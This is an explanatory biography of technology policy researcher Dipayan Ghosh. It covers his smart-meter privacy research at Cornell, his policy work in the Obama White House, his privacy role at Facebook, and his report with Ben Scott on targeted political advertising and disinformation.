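# Dipayan Ghosh: his career from Cornell to the Obama White House, Facebook and Harvard

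## Who is Dipayan Ghosh, and what did his doctorate study?

Dipayan Ghosh is an American engineer and technology policy researcher. He advised the Obama White House on technology and economic policy, worked on privacy policy at Facebook, and then became co-director of the Digital Platforms & Democracy Project at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. For most of his career he has worked on how companies use personal data, starting with his doctoral research at Cornell on companies that sold electricity.

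| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| Before the White House, years unknown | Postdoctoral scholar at Berkeley's School of Information; fellow at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy |
| From 2013 | Technology and economic policy adviser, Obama White House |
| Until 2017 | Privacy and public policy adviser, Facebook |
| By 2018 | Fellow at New America, a think tank, and at the Shorenstein Center, Harvard Kennedy School |
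| By 2020 | Co-director, Digital Platforms & Democracy Project, Harvard Kennedy School; teaching at Harvard Law School |

These dates are less certain than a table suggests, because most come from short biographies that conferences, publishers and universities print, usually from text the speaker or author supplies. The 2013 start rests on UConn Today's *Dipayan Ghosh* (2014), a University of Connecticut news article from April of that year. It says he took up the role "last year", although its introductory line says he is "interning" there "this semester". The 2017 departure from Facebook comes from a bookseller's author note, AbeBooks' *Dipayan Ghosh*. He had probably joined Facebook by about 2016, since he already held the job when UConn Today interviewed him for *Questions And Answers with UConn Alum Dipayan Ghosh*, shortly after Forbes put him on its "30 Under 30" list. UConn Engineering's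 *Dipayan P. Ghosh* dates that listing to 2016 and also mentions a fellowship at the Center for Democracy and Technology, without giving a year.

The later rows are based on two speaker notes, re:publica's *Dipayan Ghosh* from 2018 and FWD50's *Dipayan Ghosh* from 2020. Just Security's *Dipayan Ghosh* gives his Shorenstein fellowship title as Joan Shorenstein Fellow, while Open to Debate's *Dipayan Ghosh* gives it as Pozen Fellow. He may have held the two titles one after the other.

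### Degrees and early fellowships

Ghosh earned his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the University of Connecticut in 2010, with minors in mathematics, economics and nanotechnology. As an undergraduate he worked on problems in mathematics and optimization in Peter Luh's laboratory. He then went to Cornell for a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, funded by the Department of Defense and the chip company Qualcomm, according to UConn Today. Stephen Wicker supervised him. Ghosh told the trade journalist John Eggerton, in *Going Public on Privacy*, that he came to the subject through information theory, which he described as the study of sending information from one point to another securely and efficiently. Several biographies, and Ghosh himself in that interview, call the field of his doctorate electrical engineering and computer science, which seems to be a different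 label for the same degree.

He also holds an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. FWD50 listed the degree in 2020, but neither FWD50 nor UConn Engineering gives a year for it. re:publica left it out in 2018, but short biographies can omit degrees for many reasons, so the omission doesn't show when he earned it.

The only source for the Berkeley and Princeton posts is UConn's *Dipayan Ghosh*, an undated speaker note for a university risk conference. It places both posts before the White House, so a doctorate, a postdoctoral position and a fellowship would all have to fit between 2010 and 2013. UConn Today mentions neither post and says he started at the White House after finishing at Cornell. Perhaps the posts were brief or overlapped with the doctorate.

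### What a smart meter discloses

Ghosh's doctoral work grew out of a problem that Wicker's group had already found in the electricity grid. A smart meter measures a household's electricity use at short intervals, typically an hour or less, and sends the readings over a network to the power company. Engineers call a network of these meters advanced metering infrastructure. In the United States, smart meters made up six percent of installed meters in 2006, according to a federal count cited in Lisovich and Wicker's *Privacy Concerns in Upcoming Residential and Commercial Demand-Response Systems*. By January 2017, 52 percent of American electricity consumers had advanced metering, according to *Aggregating Privacy-Conscious Distributed Energy Resources for Grid Service Provision* (2019).

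With the readings, electricity companies no longer need to send someone to read the meter, and they can plan generation and set prices from a detailed record of demand. The larger benefit is demand response, meaning schemes that persuade or help customers to shift their use away from busy hours. A company must have enough generating capacity for the highest peak of the day, and it spends money each time it ramps generators up and down to follow demand. If customers run their dishwashers at night, demand becomes more even and electricity may cost less to produce.

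But the same readings also reveal what people do at home. Appliances draw power in characteristic patterns, and software can separate these patterns from a home's total consumption and match each one against a database of known devices. Engineers call this nonintrusive load monitoring because nobody has to enter the home. Lisovich and Wicker describe how an analyst can then combine the appliance record with context, such as the number and ages of the residents or their income records, to infer when they sleep and eat, what they prefer, and even what they believe.

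They tested this in a student residence with three occupants. A monitor on the breaker panel recorded power use to the nearest watt, every second or every fifteen seconds, for about two weeks. Cameras outside the private rooms filmed the residents, and one of them used the footage to log who came in, cooked, slept or switched on which lamp. The researchers then checked their software's inferences from the electricity data against this log. Lisovich and Wicker report that the software could estimate personal information with high accuracy, using only moderately sophisticated equipment.

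The experiment covered only one house, and its readings were far more frequent than the hourly ones an ordinary smart meter sends. Load-monitoring systems of the time needed data every second or faster to work well, though the researchers thought that coarser data could still give useful results. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what fine-grained data makes possible, but weaker evidence about a typical meter. Some of the most sensitive facts need little detail, however, and whether anyone is at home is among the easiest things to estimate. Even the most detailed readings cannot show which of several people who came home together turned on the light, or reveal the presence of someone who touches no appliance.

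Lisovich and Wicker give examples of who might want this information. They point to Austin, Texas, where the police had an agreement to search the city utility's records, without a warrant, for the heavy power use of indoor marijuana growers. They also imagine an employer checking on a sick-day claim, and a marketer who notices a failing appliance and sends an advertisement for repairs. In *Inferring Personal Information from Demand-Response Systems* (2010), a published article on the same theme, Lisovich, Mulligan and Wicker warned about the growing number of firms offering to help consumers manage their energy, because each of them can also see the data.

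### From a private design to the economics of adopting it

Wicker and Robert Thomas set out a technical answer in a January 2011 conference paper, *A privacy-aware architecture for demand response systems*. *Effects of Risk on Privacy Contracts for Demand-Side Management* (2014) cites it, as does other later work on the economics of metering. According to a summary of the Cornell project in Grantome, a database of research grants, the system steers demand through the changing price of electricity and combines public-key cryptography with an analysis of which data has to move where.

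In public-key cryptography, each party has a public key and a secret key. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can open it. This keeps eavesdroppers out, but it doesn't stop a company that opens the message legitimately from selling the contents. To address that, the designer has to ask what the company needs to receive. If the price is sent to the house and a device there decides when to run the dishwasher, the company has much less need to know about the dishwasher.

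However, private meters protect people only if companies install them, and Ghosh's own contribution starts with this problem. In *Economic analysis of privacy-aware Advanced Metering Infrastructure adoption*, a four-page paper for an engineering conference in Washington in January 2012, Ghosh, Schrader and colleagues (2012) observed that consumers would prefer private meters, while companies would prefer the other kind because they could profit from selling the usage data. Regulators therefore cannot assume that a good design will spread on its merits. The paper uses the theory of consumer choice to compare two possible regulatory regimes. For each, it works out the economic conditions under which private meters are adopted at equilibrium, when neither side has a reason to change course. It then predicts the rate of adoption under each regime and makes recommendations to regulators.

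A year later Ghosh turned from privacy in the home to privacy in electric cars. Under the "vehicle-to-grid" idea, electric cars draw power when they need it and sell some back to help keep the grid stable. The electricity company, or a middleman who pools many cars, must track each vehicle's charging status for planning and billing. In *A Privacy-Aware Design for the Vehicle-to-Grid Framework*, Ghosh, Thomas and Wicker (2013) argued that charging records expose drivers' habits and preferences unless designers make privacy a primary concern from the start, and they outlined an architecture that would do so. Millions of household meters were already installed, but vehicle-to-grid was still a proposal, so engineers could build privacy in before anyone depended on income from the data.

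According to a 2014 summary in UConn Today, Ghosh argued in his thesis that engineers can usually devise a technical solution for privacy, but that getting people to adopt it is harder because the parties involved have conflicting objectives. He used game theory and cryptography to design privacy-aware technologies and set out the economic conditions that would ensure their adoption.

### A worked example

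A small game illustrates the kind of reasoning involved, though it does not come from the thesis and its numbers are invented. An electricity company and a consumer each choose privacy (P) or no privacy (N). For the company, P means installing a meter that prevents it from getting detailed readings, and N means collecting the readings and selling them. For the consumer, P means paying a small surcharge and keeping a secret key safe, and N means doing neither. Each cell lists the company's payoff first, then the consumer's.

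| | Consumer chooses P | Consumer chooses N |
|---|---|---|
| **Company chooses P** | 4, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Company chooses N** | 6, 2 | 5, 4 |

If the consumer chooses P, the company gets 4 from P and 6 from N. If the consumer chooses N, the company gets 3 from P and 5 from N. The company picks N because it gets 2 more that way whatever the consumer does. The consumer then gets 2 from paying for protection that does not work and 4 from going without it, so the consumer also picks N. Both choosing N is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone.

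If both chose privacy, the consumer's payoff would rise from 4 to 5 and the company's would fall from 5 to 4. A private deal does not help, since the consumer would pay at most 1 for the change and the company would accept no less than 1. Better encryption does not help either, unless it changes the payoffs.

Now suppose that a regulator fines the company 3 whenever it chooses N. Its payoffs in the bottom row fall from 6 and 5 to 3 and 2. P is now better for the company whatever the consumer does (4 against 3, or 3 against 2), and if the company chooses P, the consumer prefers P too, by 5 to 3. Privacy on both sides becomes the only equilibrium, so the company never pays the fine. Any fine above 2 has the same effect. At exactly 2, the company is indifferent and both the private and the non-private outcome are equilibria, while a fine below 2 does not change the outcome.

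Years later Ghosh gave Eggerton a similar account of his approach, using an electricity company as his example. He wanted an equilibrium in which "both the consumer and the company choose privacy rather than no privacy", and he thought sensible regulation and user education were both good from an economic point of view. In the game, education alone achieves nothing, because the company prefers N however well informed its customer is. Once the fine is in place, education can decide the outcome. A consumer who doesn't know what the readings disclose might value the private arrangement at 2 when it is really worth 5, and would then choose N even though the company had chosen P, leaving each with 3. Ghosh also told Eggerton that pressure from advocates and the public has changed how corporations behave. If bad publicity lowers the company's payoff by more than 2, it has the same effect as the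 fine.

The model assumes that the consumer knows what the company collects and what privacy is worth, which is hard to know when the harm comes from what somebody else infers, out of sight, from meter readings. It also assumes that the regulator can see which choice the company made, and that the company cannot pass the fine on in its bills, though an electricity company with captive customers might well try. Finally, a single consumer represents all of them, although households surely differ in how much they care about privacy.

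*Privacy and Customer Segmentation in the Smart Grid* (2014) starts from that last difficulty. It proposes that the company offer a choice of contracts with different levels of privacy. Customers show by their choice how much they value privacy, the company can pay the less concerned ones to share finer data, and insurance contracts cover them against a breach. This would need no fine, but it depends even more on customers knowing what they are giving up, and a company that is free to sell the readings without asking has little reason to offer such contracts.

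Westrich (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data*, describes two 2011 decisions by California's utilities commission that require strict protection of customers' energy data. Westrich asks how a company can still learn something useful from its meters under those rules, and considers methods including synthetic data and differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to results so that no single household stands out. Rules like these give companies their own reason to want privacy-preserving technology, which is the change in incentives that Ghosh argues for. Data on adoption would be needed to tell how far the rules have changed what companies install.

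## What did he work on in the Obama White House?

After modelling privacy rules, Ghosh worked on actual ones at the White House. He told Eggerton that his appointment covered both the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Economic Council. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate research across federal agencies. President Clinton set up the National Economic Council in 1993 to do similar work for economic policy. Staff at both offices prepare the president's positions and try to get departments to agree on them, but neither office makes or enforces law.

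Within OSTP, Ghosh worked for the US Chief Technology Officer (CTO), a position that President Obama created in 2009, according to AIP's *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. EdScoop's *Key goal of OSTP policy advisor Dipayan Ghosh*, a profile from his time there, describes him as a policy adviser to Megan Smith, then the CTO. It lists open educational resources, big data and privacy among his subjects. His UConn speaker note adds cyber policy and spectrum, the radio frequencies that wireless services use.

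The sources disagree about when he started. TIME's author note, *Dipayan Ghosh and Ben Scott*, gives his White House years as 2014 to 2015. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles political figures and groups, gives 2013 to 2015 and cites his New America biography. A University of Connecticut article from his time in the job also points to 2013, so that date is better supported. He may have arrived as an intern in 2013 and become an adviser in 2014.

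The clearest evidence of his own work is *Open Education Week 2015* (2015), a White House blog post he signed that March with Sara Trettin of the Department of Education. It promotes teaching materials that anyone may copy and adapt for free. It describes a Labor Department grant programme that had helped more than 700 colleges start over 1,500 programmes of study, and that required colleges to license what they made with the money for free reuse. It also announces three State Department trials abroad. His part in the larger policies is harder to establish, because many people worked on them.

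### The Podesta review

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, began disclosing how the US government collected the phone records and online communications of millions of people. On January 17, 2014, in a speech about reforming intelligence gathering, Obama asked his counselor John Podesta to spend 90 days studying "big data" and privacy. The term means data sets too large, varied or fast-moving for older methods of analysis. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) describes the review as a "scoping exercise", meant to identify problems and set an agenda.

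Podesta worked with the secretaries of commerce and energy and the heads of Ghosh's two offices. Their final report, *Big Data* (Executive Office of the President, 2014), lists the organisations they consulted, including Facebook, the National Security Agency and the American Civil Liberties Union. OSTP helped organise three university conferences and received 76 written comments. A web survey drew 24,092 responses, though the respondents were not a representative sample.

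Ghosh told Eggerton that "we" engaged with banks, internet companies and civil rights groups. The report names four principal staff authors, Nicole Wong, R. David Edelman, Christopher Kirchhoff and Kristina Costa, but not Ghosh. He was probably one of the staff who supported the review. One footnote has a Cornell connection because it cites Wicker and Thomas's 2011 paper on private metering. Ghosh may have suggested the paper, but it was public and anyone could have found it.

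The group made six recommendations. It asked Congress to replace 47 state laws on data breaches with a single national standard, and to give digital messages the same protection from government searches as papers. It asked the Commerce Department to draft a law based on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the administration had published in 2012, before Ghosh arrived. It also asked federal agencies to extend privacy protections to foreigners where practicable, ensure that data from schools was used for educational purposes, and acquire the technical skills to detect discrimination.

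The group also doubted that "notice and consent" alone could still protect people. Under that approach, a company describes what it will do with someone's data and the person agrees. But a company may find a new use for the data years later, or identify people by combining data sets that contain no names. The group therefore suggested focusing more on how companies use data, and making them responsible for the harm, instead of relying on customers to read and understand every notice.

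Common Dreams (2014), a progressive news site, objected that the report largely left out government surveillance, although anger about surveillance had led to the review. The omission was partly because the administration was reviewing intelligence gathering separately. But respondents to the web survey were most wary of intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and a majority said they trusted them "not at all".

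### Algorithmic discrimination and Street Bump

According to Ghosh, civil rights groups made algorithmic discrimination a prominent issue in the review. The report compares it to redlining, in which American banks marked off neighbourhoods where they refused to lend, shutting out African-Americans, Latinos, Asians and Jews. A program that uses addresses can have the same effect without any information about race, because an address often indicates race.

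One of the report's examples is E-Verify, a federal database that employers use to check whether new staff may work in the United States. A 2009 evaluation found that the system initially failed to confirm 0.3 percent of citizens and 2.1 percent of non-citizens, a rate seven times as high. The report presents later improvements as a success. Over five years, initial mismatches fell by 60 percent for citizens and 30 percent for non-citizens. The smaller drop for non-citizens means that the relative gap between the two groups widened.

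The authors also worried about private companies. Data brokers, which compile profiles of people they have no direct dealings with, were selling scores that estimated a person's ability to pay or job security. Federal law gave people the right to see and correct the records behind their credit scores, but not those behind these newer scores.

In his interview with Eggerton, Ghosh gave the example of Street Bump, an app for finding potholes in Boston. A driver switches it on and leaves the phone in a cupholder. When the car hits a bump, the phone's motion sensor registers the jolt, its GPS receiver records the location, and the app sends both to the city.

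But poor and elderly people are less likely to own a smartphone or download the app. Suppose two districts have equally bad roads and the same number of drivers, but 60 percent of drivers use the app in the richer district and 20 percent in the poorer one. The richer district will send about three times as many reports. If the city assigns repair crews by the number of reports, the richer district will also get about three times as many crews, even though nobody intended to favour it.

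Ghosh told Eggerton that the repaired potholes did turn out to be in richer, younger neighbourhoods, and that the designers then compensated. According to the Executive Office of the President, however, the designers noticed the risk before they released the app to the public. They first gave it to city road inspectors, who cover all parts of Boston equally, and added the public's data afterwards.

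*App shows jarring role of cast-metal covers in Boston* (Moskowitz, 2012) reports that 25 city employees tested the app, which supports part of the second version. Their testing would prevent the bias only if they drove all over the city. Reich (2013) reports a talk in which Kate Crawford, a visiting professor at MIT, treated the uneven coverage as a flaw in the project, but the surviving summary of her argument is about who supplies the data and does not mention unequal repairs. The City of Boston's own history, *Street Bump*, does not mention them either.

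The government's account comes entirely from the project's former manager, who had a reason to present the project well. But it is more detailed than Ghosh's, and officials from the Chief Technology Officer's office conducted the interview. Ghosh probably misremembered a harm that the designers had avoided as one they had corrected. He drew the lesson that such problems are very hard to foresee, and that engineers should monitor the results of their algorithms. If Boston's designers did foresee the problem, it is also worth asking before release who will be missing from the data.

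The tests also showed that manhole covers and other metal fittings caused more bumps than the potholes Boston had been looking for. Moskowitz reported about eight times as many. The City of Boston says sunken manhole covers caused four times as many bumps as potholes, and that it worked with utility companies to fix 1,250 of the worst covers.

### The consumer and student privacy bills

The administration published its draft of the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act on February 27, 2015. Ghosh described it as a result of the Podesta review. Eggerton credits him with trying to put "legislative legs" under a "Broadband Bill of Rights", presumably a slip for this bill. Neither identifies any clause as Ghosh's work.

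The White House's *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act of 2015* would have covered most businesses and nonprofits with more than five employees that handled data from at least 10,000 people or devices a year, and some smaller ones with sensitive data. These organizations would have had to explain what data they collected and why, give people reasonable control over it, let them see and dispute their records, keep the data secure, and delete it or remove identifying details once it had served its purpose.

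Many of these duties depended on context. A company could use data in ways that people would reasonably expect from their dealings with it. For other uses, it would have to analyse the privacy risks, warn people and offer them a way to reduce their exposure. It could skip these last two steps if a "privacy review board", approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found them impractical and judged that the likely benefits outweighed the risks.

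The draft also required a company to test for discrimination if it analysed data out of context and then made adverse decisions about several people, such as refusing them credit. The test had to check whether the analysis disproportionately harmed groups defined by race, sex, age or similar traits. The company had to conduct the test properly and keep the results, but did not have to publish them or reverse any decision.

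The FTC could have sought up to $35,000 for each day of a violation or, after notifying the company, up to $5,000 for each affected consumer, but the total could not exceed $25 million. A violation affecting 5,000 people could reach that limit, and one affecting 100 million people could cost the company at most 25 cents per person. Like a fine that is too low in the smart-meter game, this penalty might not have deterred a very large company, which could have earned more by breaking the rules, at least until a court ordered it to stop.

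Rampton (2015) reported for Reuters, in *White House releases draft bill to protect consumer data privacy*, that both sides objected as soon as the draft appeared. Privacy groups thought it left companies too much room to decide what was reasonable. They also objected that it would override most state privacy laws, including stricter ones in California, according to Flaherty (2015) in *White House introduces bill to protect consumer data privacy*. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy told Flaherty that the bill was "a big victory for the tech industry" because it sidelined the FTC, which would not get the general rule-making power that advocates wanted.

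Industry groups, by contrast, found it too strict. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry, privacy groups at odds in opposition to Obama's consumer data plan* quotes the head of the Consumer Electronics Association warning that broad definitions and steep penalties would burden technology companies with uncertainty. But Microsoft welcomed the draft as "a good place to start the conversation", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *White House proposes broad consumer-data privacy bill*.

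With so few supporters, the draft had little chance in a Congress that Obama's opponents controlled. Within days, a note from the law firm Wiley, *President's Controversial Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act Informs Federal Privacy Dialogue* (2015), called it "almost certainly a non-starter" and described it mainly as a way to advance discussion. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Christian Science Monitor that a more privacy-friendly version would have drawn its loudest protests from industry instead. That seems right and suggests that better drafting alone would not have saved the bill.

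The Student Digital Privacy Act, which Obama proposed in January 2015, was narrower. It would have barred companies from using data they collected in schools to target advertising at students, and from selling it for purposes unrelated to education. Ghosh told Eggerton that it had bipartisan support in both chambers but had not moved forward. Republican Luke Messer and Democrat Jared Polis introduced a House version in April 2015, but it never came to a vote.

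### Net neutrality and Title II

Ghosh also worked on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must not block, slow or favour particular traffic. In January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down most of the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) net neutrality rules. The FCC had classified broadband as an "information service", a lightly regulated category, so the court ruled that the agency could not impose duties that the law reserves for common carriers, companies such as telephone operators that must serve everyone on fair terms.

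One option was to reclassify broadband under Title II, the part of the Communications Act that governs common carriers. Obama urged the FCC to do this in November 2014, though without regulating prices. He could not order it, because the FCC is an independent agency. Ghosh recalled that the recommendation "came out on YouTube, of all places", and that many groups across the White House had worked on it. The question was both technical and economic, so it suited Ghosh, who had a post in both offices, but in his account he doesn't separate his contribution from that of the other groups.

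The FCC voted three to two in February 2015 to adopt the Title II rules, which banned blocking, slowing traffic and charging websites for faster delivery. An appeals court upheld the rules in 2016. After the presidency changed hands, a new FCC majority repealed them in December 2017, and the same court let most of the repeal stand in 2019. The FCC restored the rules in April 2024 under President Biden.

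Judges had usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so the same court could approve both the rules and their repeal. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. On January 2, 2025, a different federal appeals court read the law for itself, held that broadband is an information service, and struck down the restored rules. State laws such as California's remained in force.

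## What did he do at Facebook, and why did he leave?

Ghosh joined Facebook in 2015 and left in early 2017. The White House he came from had just proposed a consumer privacy law, and he later recalled that Facebook, like the other large internet companies, had been "very reticent" about it. He said this in *Dipayan Ghosh*, a July 2018 interview with the American public television series Frontline that is his fullest account of the job.

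He worked in Facebook's Washington office, on the privacy team within its policy organisation. He told Frontline that he helped develop products with users' privacy in mind and helped work out the company's positions on public policy. A UConn speaker note written soon after he started lists his subjects as US privacy and cyber policy. re:publica adds telecommunications and the ethical design of algorithms.

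Descriptions of his rank vary. According to re:publica, he worked on "global" privacy issues and led "strategic efforts". Jackson, in *Forum Q&A*, an interview for the National Endowment for Democracy, calls him the US privacy adviser, as Ghosh did himself. *How one former Facebook executive thinks the company should fix itself* (2018), an interview by Newton in The Verge, calls him an executive in its headline but an adviser in the text. "Adviser" fits better, since no source mentions a department he ran or a product decision that was his to make.

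His role also limited his influence. Ghosh told Newton that the advertising and product management teams largely defined what Facebook built. When Frontline's interviewer compared privacy work at Facebook to climate policy at Exxon, Ghosh called it a fair comparison, because the privacy team had to act as a check on the business that paid for it. He said the company looked for solutions that protected both its commercial interest and its users, but he would not describe a particular dispute, so his account doesn't show how often Facebook decided in favor of privacy. When Frontline asked whether he had made an impact there, he said he had made more of one since leaving.

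### Safe Harbor

Ghosh told Eggerton that he moved to Facebook because of the Safe Harbor negotiations with Europe. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, and the United States has no general privacy law. Safe Harbor, which dates from 2000, allowed American companies to receive Europeans' data if they certified that they followed seven privacy principles.

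After the Snowden disclosures, an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. His case reached the EU's top court, which struck down Safe Harbor on October 6, 2015. A successor, Privacy Shield, took effect in July 2016, but the same court struck it down in July 2020 in another case involving Schrems and Facebook. The European Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in 2023.

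Facebook was therefore an obvious place for someone interested in these negotiations, although the governments did the negotiating and no source explains what Ghosh contributed from inside the company. He told Frontline that he joined because he admired Facebook and thought that companies like it made the biggest decisions about privacy in the world.

### The Clinton campaign and the 2016 election

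While he worked at Facebook, Ghosh also helped Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Harvard Magazine's *Dipayan Ghosh on how Russia hacked its way into our politics* says he "consulted" on it, and New America's *Through the Revolving Door Between Facebook and Democrats* (2018), a notice for a Slate podcast, calls him a former adviser to the campaign. Ghosh was more specific when he told Frontline that he was a volunteer, not a campaign employee, and one of many people from industry and public interest groups who contributed to the campaign's technology policy.

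He didn't say when he started or stopped. He said he knew little about how the campaign used Facebook, so there is no sign that he worked on the campaign's advertising. But a Facebook employee who helps write a candidate's technology policy has a possible conflict of interest, and none of these accounts mentions whether the company approved the arrangement or set conditions.

Facebook had become a political subject by then. Early in 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported claims that the staff who chose Facebook's "Trending" topics were biased against conservatives. Ghosh told Frontline that the company responded by relying more on algorithms to choose what people saw, and he linked that change to the later trouble over false news. He remembered the constant press coverage as "mind numbing", but said he also began to wonder whether sorting people into like-minded groups was good for democracy.

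On election night he was at the Javits Center in New York, where Clinton's supporters had expected to celebrate. New America's *Once Cozy With Silicon Valley, Democrats Grow Wary of Tech Giants* (2018), an excerpt from a New York Times article, describes his four-hour drive back to Washington for morning meetings at Facebook. On the way he began to wonder whether false news had affected voters, and how campaigns and outsiders had used ads on the site.

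He resigned a few months later. Frontline asked whether he was still at Facebook when news broke that Russians might have used it to interfere in the election, and he thought so but could not quite remember. If Frontline meant the advertisements that Facebook traced to Russia, he was probably mistaken, because the company did not disclose them until September 2017. He more likely left because of the general worries of that winter than because of any particular discovery about Russia.

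### What he said about the company afterwards

Ghosh has given several accounts of Facebook since he left. The latest one below is *A New Social Contract for Big Tech* (2020), a Brookings podcast interview about his book.

| Date | Interview | His view of Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 2017 | Eggerton | Its privacy settings are "top of the line", and it is moving in the right direction on false news |
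| January 2018 | Newton | It takes the problem seriously, but its early efforts were not enough; social networks are still a net positive for democracy |
| July 2018 | Frontline | Its privacy staff are excellent, but its business model conflicts with privacy, and change has to be forced from outside |
| July 2020 | Brookings | It is one of several dominant companies that exploit people economically, and it profits from lies and hatred |

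The first three accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can offer good privacy settings, which control what other users see, while collecting a great deal of data for itself. Ghosh was still praising his former colleagues in July 2018, when he called Facebook's response to the Russian campaign "appropriate", but he came to blame the business model more.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal may have hardened his view. In March 2018, between the second and third interviews, newspapers reported that the political consultancy had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles without their owners' knowledge. Loyalty probably softened his earlier comments, since he told Frontline that questioning the company's sincerity felt like "a character attack" on people he had worked with. But in 2020 he was promoting a book whose subtitle calls Silicon Valley "destructive by design".

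His explanation for leaving has been more consistent. He told Newton that what he had seen of social media and politics in 2016 was "just nuts" and that something needed to be done. He told Frontline that the election played a part, but as "more of an academic point". He said he had enjoyed the job and wanted to study the problem independently. He declined to say whether the company's values matched his own.

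### New America and "Digital Deceit"

Ghosh was a fellow on New America's new public interest technology team. Harvard Magazine reports that he spent the months right after the election researching Russian disinformation. But soon after he arrived at New America, he told Eggerton he was working on a different project, about how to build privacy and anti-discrimination policy into algorithms. He may have started the disinformation research later, or he may have been doing both.

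It led to Ghosh and Scott (2018), *#DigitalDeceit*, which Ghosh wrote with Ben Scott, a New America adviser who had worked on technology policy at the State Department. According to the foreword to a German edition, Scott and Ghosh (2018), *Digitale Werbung und politische Propaganda*, New America and Harvard's Shorenstein Center jointly published the original on January 23, 2018. The Ford Foundation funded it. Ghosh and Scott call it "a mistake to fixate on Russia" and write that Americans distribute most of the disinformation in America. This weighs against the suspicion readers might have that they were explaining away Clinton's defeat, since Scott had also advised her campaign and one of the reviewers, John Podesta, had chaired it.

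Their argument is about targeted advertising, the practice of showing each person advertisements chosen from data collected about that person. It has four steps.

A web page can place a cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise the same browser later. The site's owner may set it, for example to remember a shopping basket, but an outside company can also set cookies through many sites and so follow one browser between them. Invisible images, often a single pixel, can show that a person has opened a page or an email. A phone's location can reveal where its owner lives, works and spends the evening. Deleting cookies gives only partial protection, because a browser's settings, such as its fonts, plugins and time zone, can identify it. Ghosh and Scott cite an experiment by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in which 84 percent of participants had a unique combination.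 Facebook could also collect data about people without accounts when they visited sites that carried its "Like" button.

**Choosing an audience.** The paper compares the data behind ad targeting to a spreadsheet with one row for each person and columns for age, interests, beliefs and so on. A shoe shop can ask to reach men aged 18 to 35 in New York who like basketball and have visited a shoe manufacturer's site in the past week. The shop normally does not see their names, because the platform does the matching. An advertiser can also upload the email addresses of its 5,000 best customers and let Facebook match them to accounts. Facebook can then find perhaps 50,000 other users who resemble them, a group it calls a "lookalike" audience.

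**Testing messages.** An advertiser can find out what works by showing several versions of an advertisement to different groups and having software record the responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it tries four messages on five groups and shows each of the 20 combinations to 1,000 people. One combination gets clicks from 4 percent of viewers, and the other 19 each get clicks from 1 percent. The advertiser can then expect about 1,150 clicks if it spreads its next 100,000 advertisements evenly across all 20 combinations, or about 4,000 if it uses only the best one. According to Ghosh and Scott, some advertisers place thousands of test advertisements a day.

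**Using the same tools for politics.** That calculation doesn't depend on whether the message is true. A platform earns more when people stay longer and respond more often, and sensational or divisive falsehoods can hold attention very well. The platform therefore gains when a disinformation campaign does well, even if it doesn't want such a customer. The paper adds that a platform's algorithms learn from each campaign which people respond to which kind of message, so a clumsy campaign can benefit from what the algorithms learned from better ones. It suggests this may be how the Russian campaign of 2016 managed with mediocre technique.

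Ghosh and Scott expected Google to cooperate more readily in fighting search manipulation than platforms would on advertising, because Google gains nothing from bad results, which drive users away. Some operators trick Google into ranking a page highly for a few hours, for instance by having many sites link to one another. A week after the 2016 election, the top news result for "final election results" was an obscure blog that wrongly claimed Donald Trump had won the popular vote.

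They also anticipated software that would manage campaigns on several platforms at once and launch advertisements when a chosen event occurs. In their example, a foreign agent tracks social media posts during voting to estimate which districts have low turnout, then sends messages there to discourage people who have not yet voted. They doubted that anyone had done this in 2016 but expected artificial intelligence to make such operations easier.

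### The remedies

Ghosh and Scott wanted political advertisements to carry clear labels, and platforms to publish who paid for each one, how much it cost and whom it targeted. They also called for better cybersecurity, lessons in judging online information, journalism that does not depend on advertising, and an option for users to see posts without the platform's ranking. They generally opposed making platforms delete speech, because the First Amendment protects much disinformation.

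They did not expect transparency alone to achieve much. A public database works best when it exposes a few bad actors, and if it showed that misleading advertisements were everywhere, people might come to accept them as normal. Ghosh told Jackson that journalists and researchers would use such tools, but that the disinformation would still reach its targets. He also doubted voluntary codes of conduct. In the 2017 German election, every party except the far-right Alternative für Deutschland had agreed not to use automated accounts, and Ghosh said that party was very active online.

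Ghosh and Scott mainly proposed limiting the data available for targeting. Scott told Newton that restricting the collection of data on politically sensitive topics, and its sale for targeting, would make "a significant dent in the problem". Ghosh still wanted to permit political advertising on social media. The European Union later adopted rules of this kind, which since October 2025 have required people's explicit consent before their data is used to target them with political advertisements online. Facebook's parent company, Meta, called the rules unworkable and stopped selling political advertisements in the EU, so strict limits on targeting may also remove much of the advertising.

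### Did the messages change votes?

Ghosh and Scott's argument is weakest on whether the Russian campaign affected how people voted. They write that Russian content reached more than 125 million Facebook users, but that figure counts people who may have had a post in their feed, whether or not they read or believed it. They say only that the campaign quite possibly "worked", and do not measure its effect on voters.

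Research on the question has mostly found small effects or none. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose, but most of those experiments tested visits, phone calls and letters. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian campaign directly by comparing the posts that about 1,500 Americans could have seen on Twitter in 2016 with their answers to repeated surveys. One percent of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

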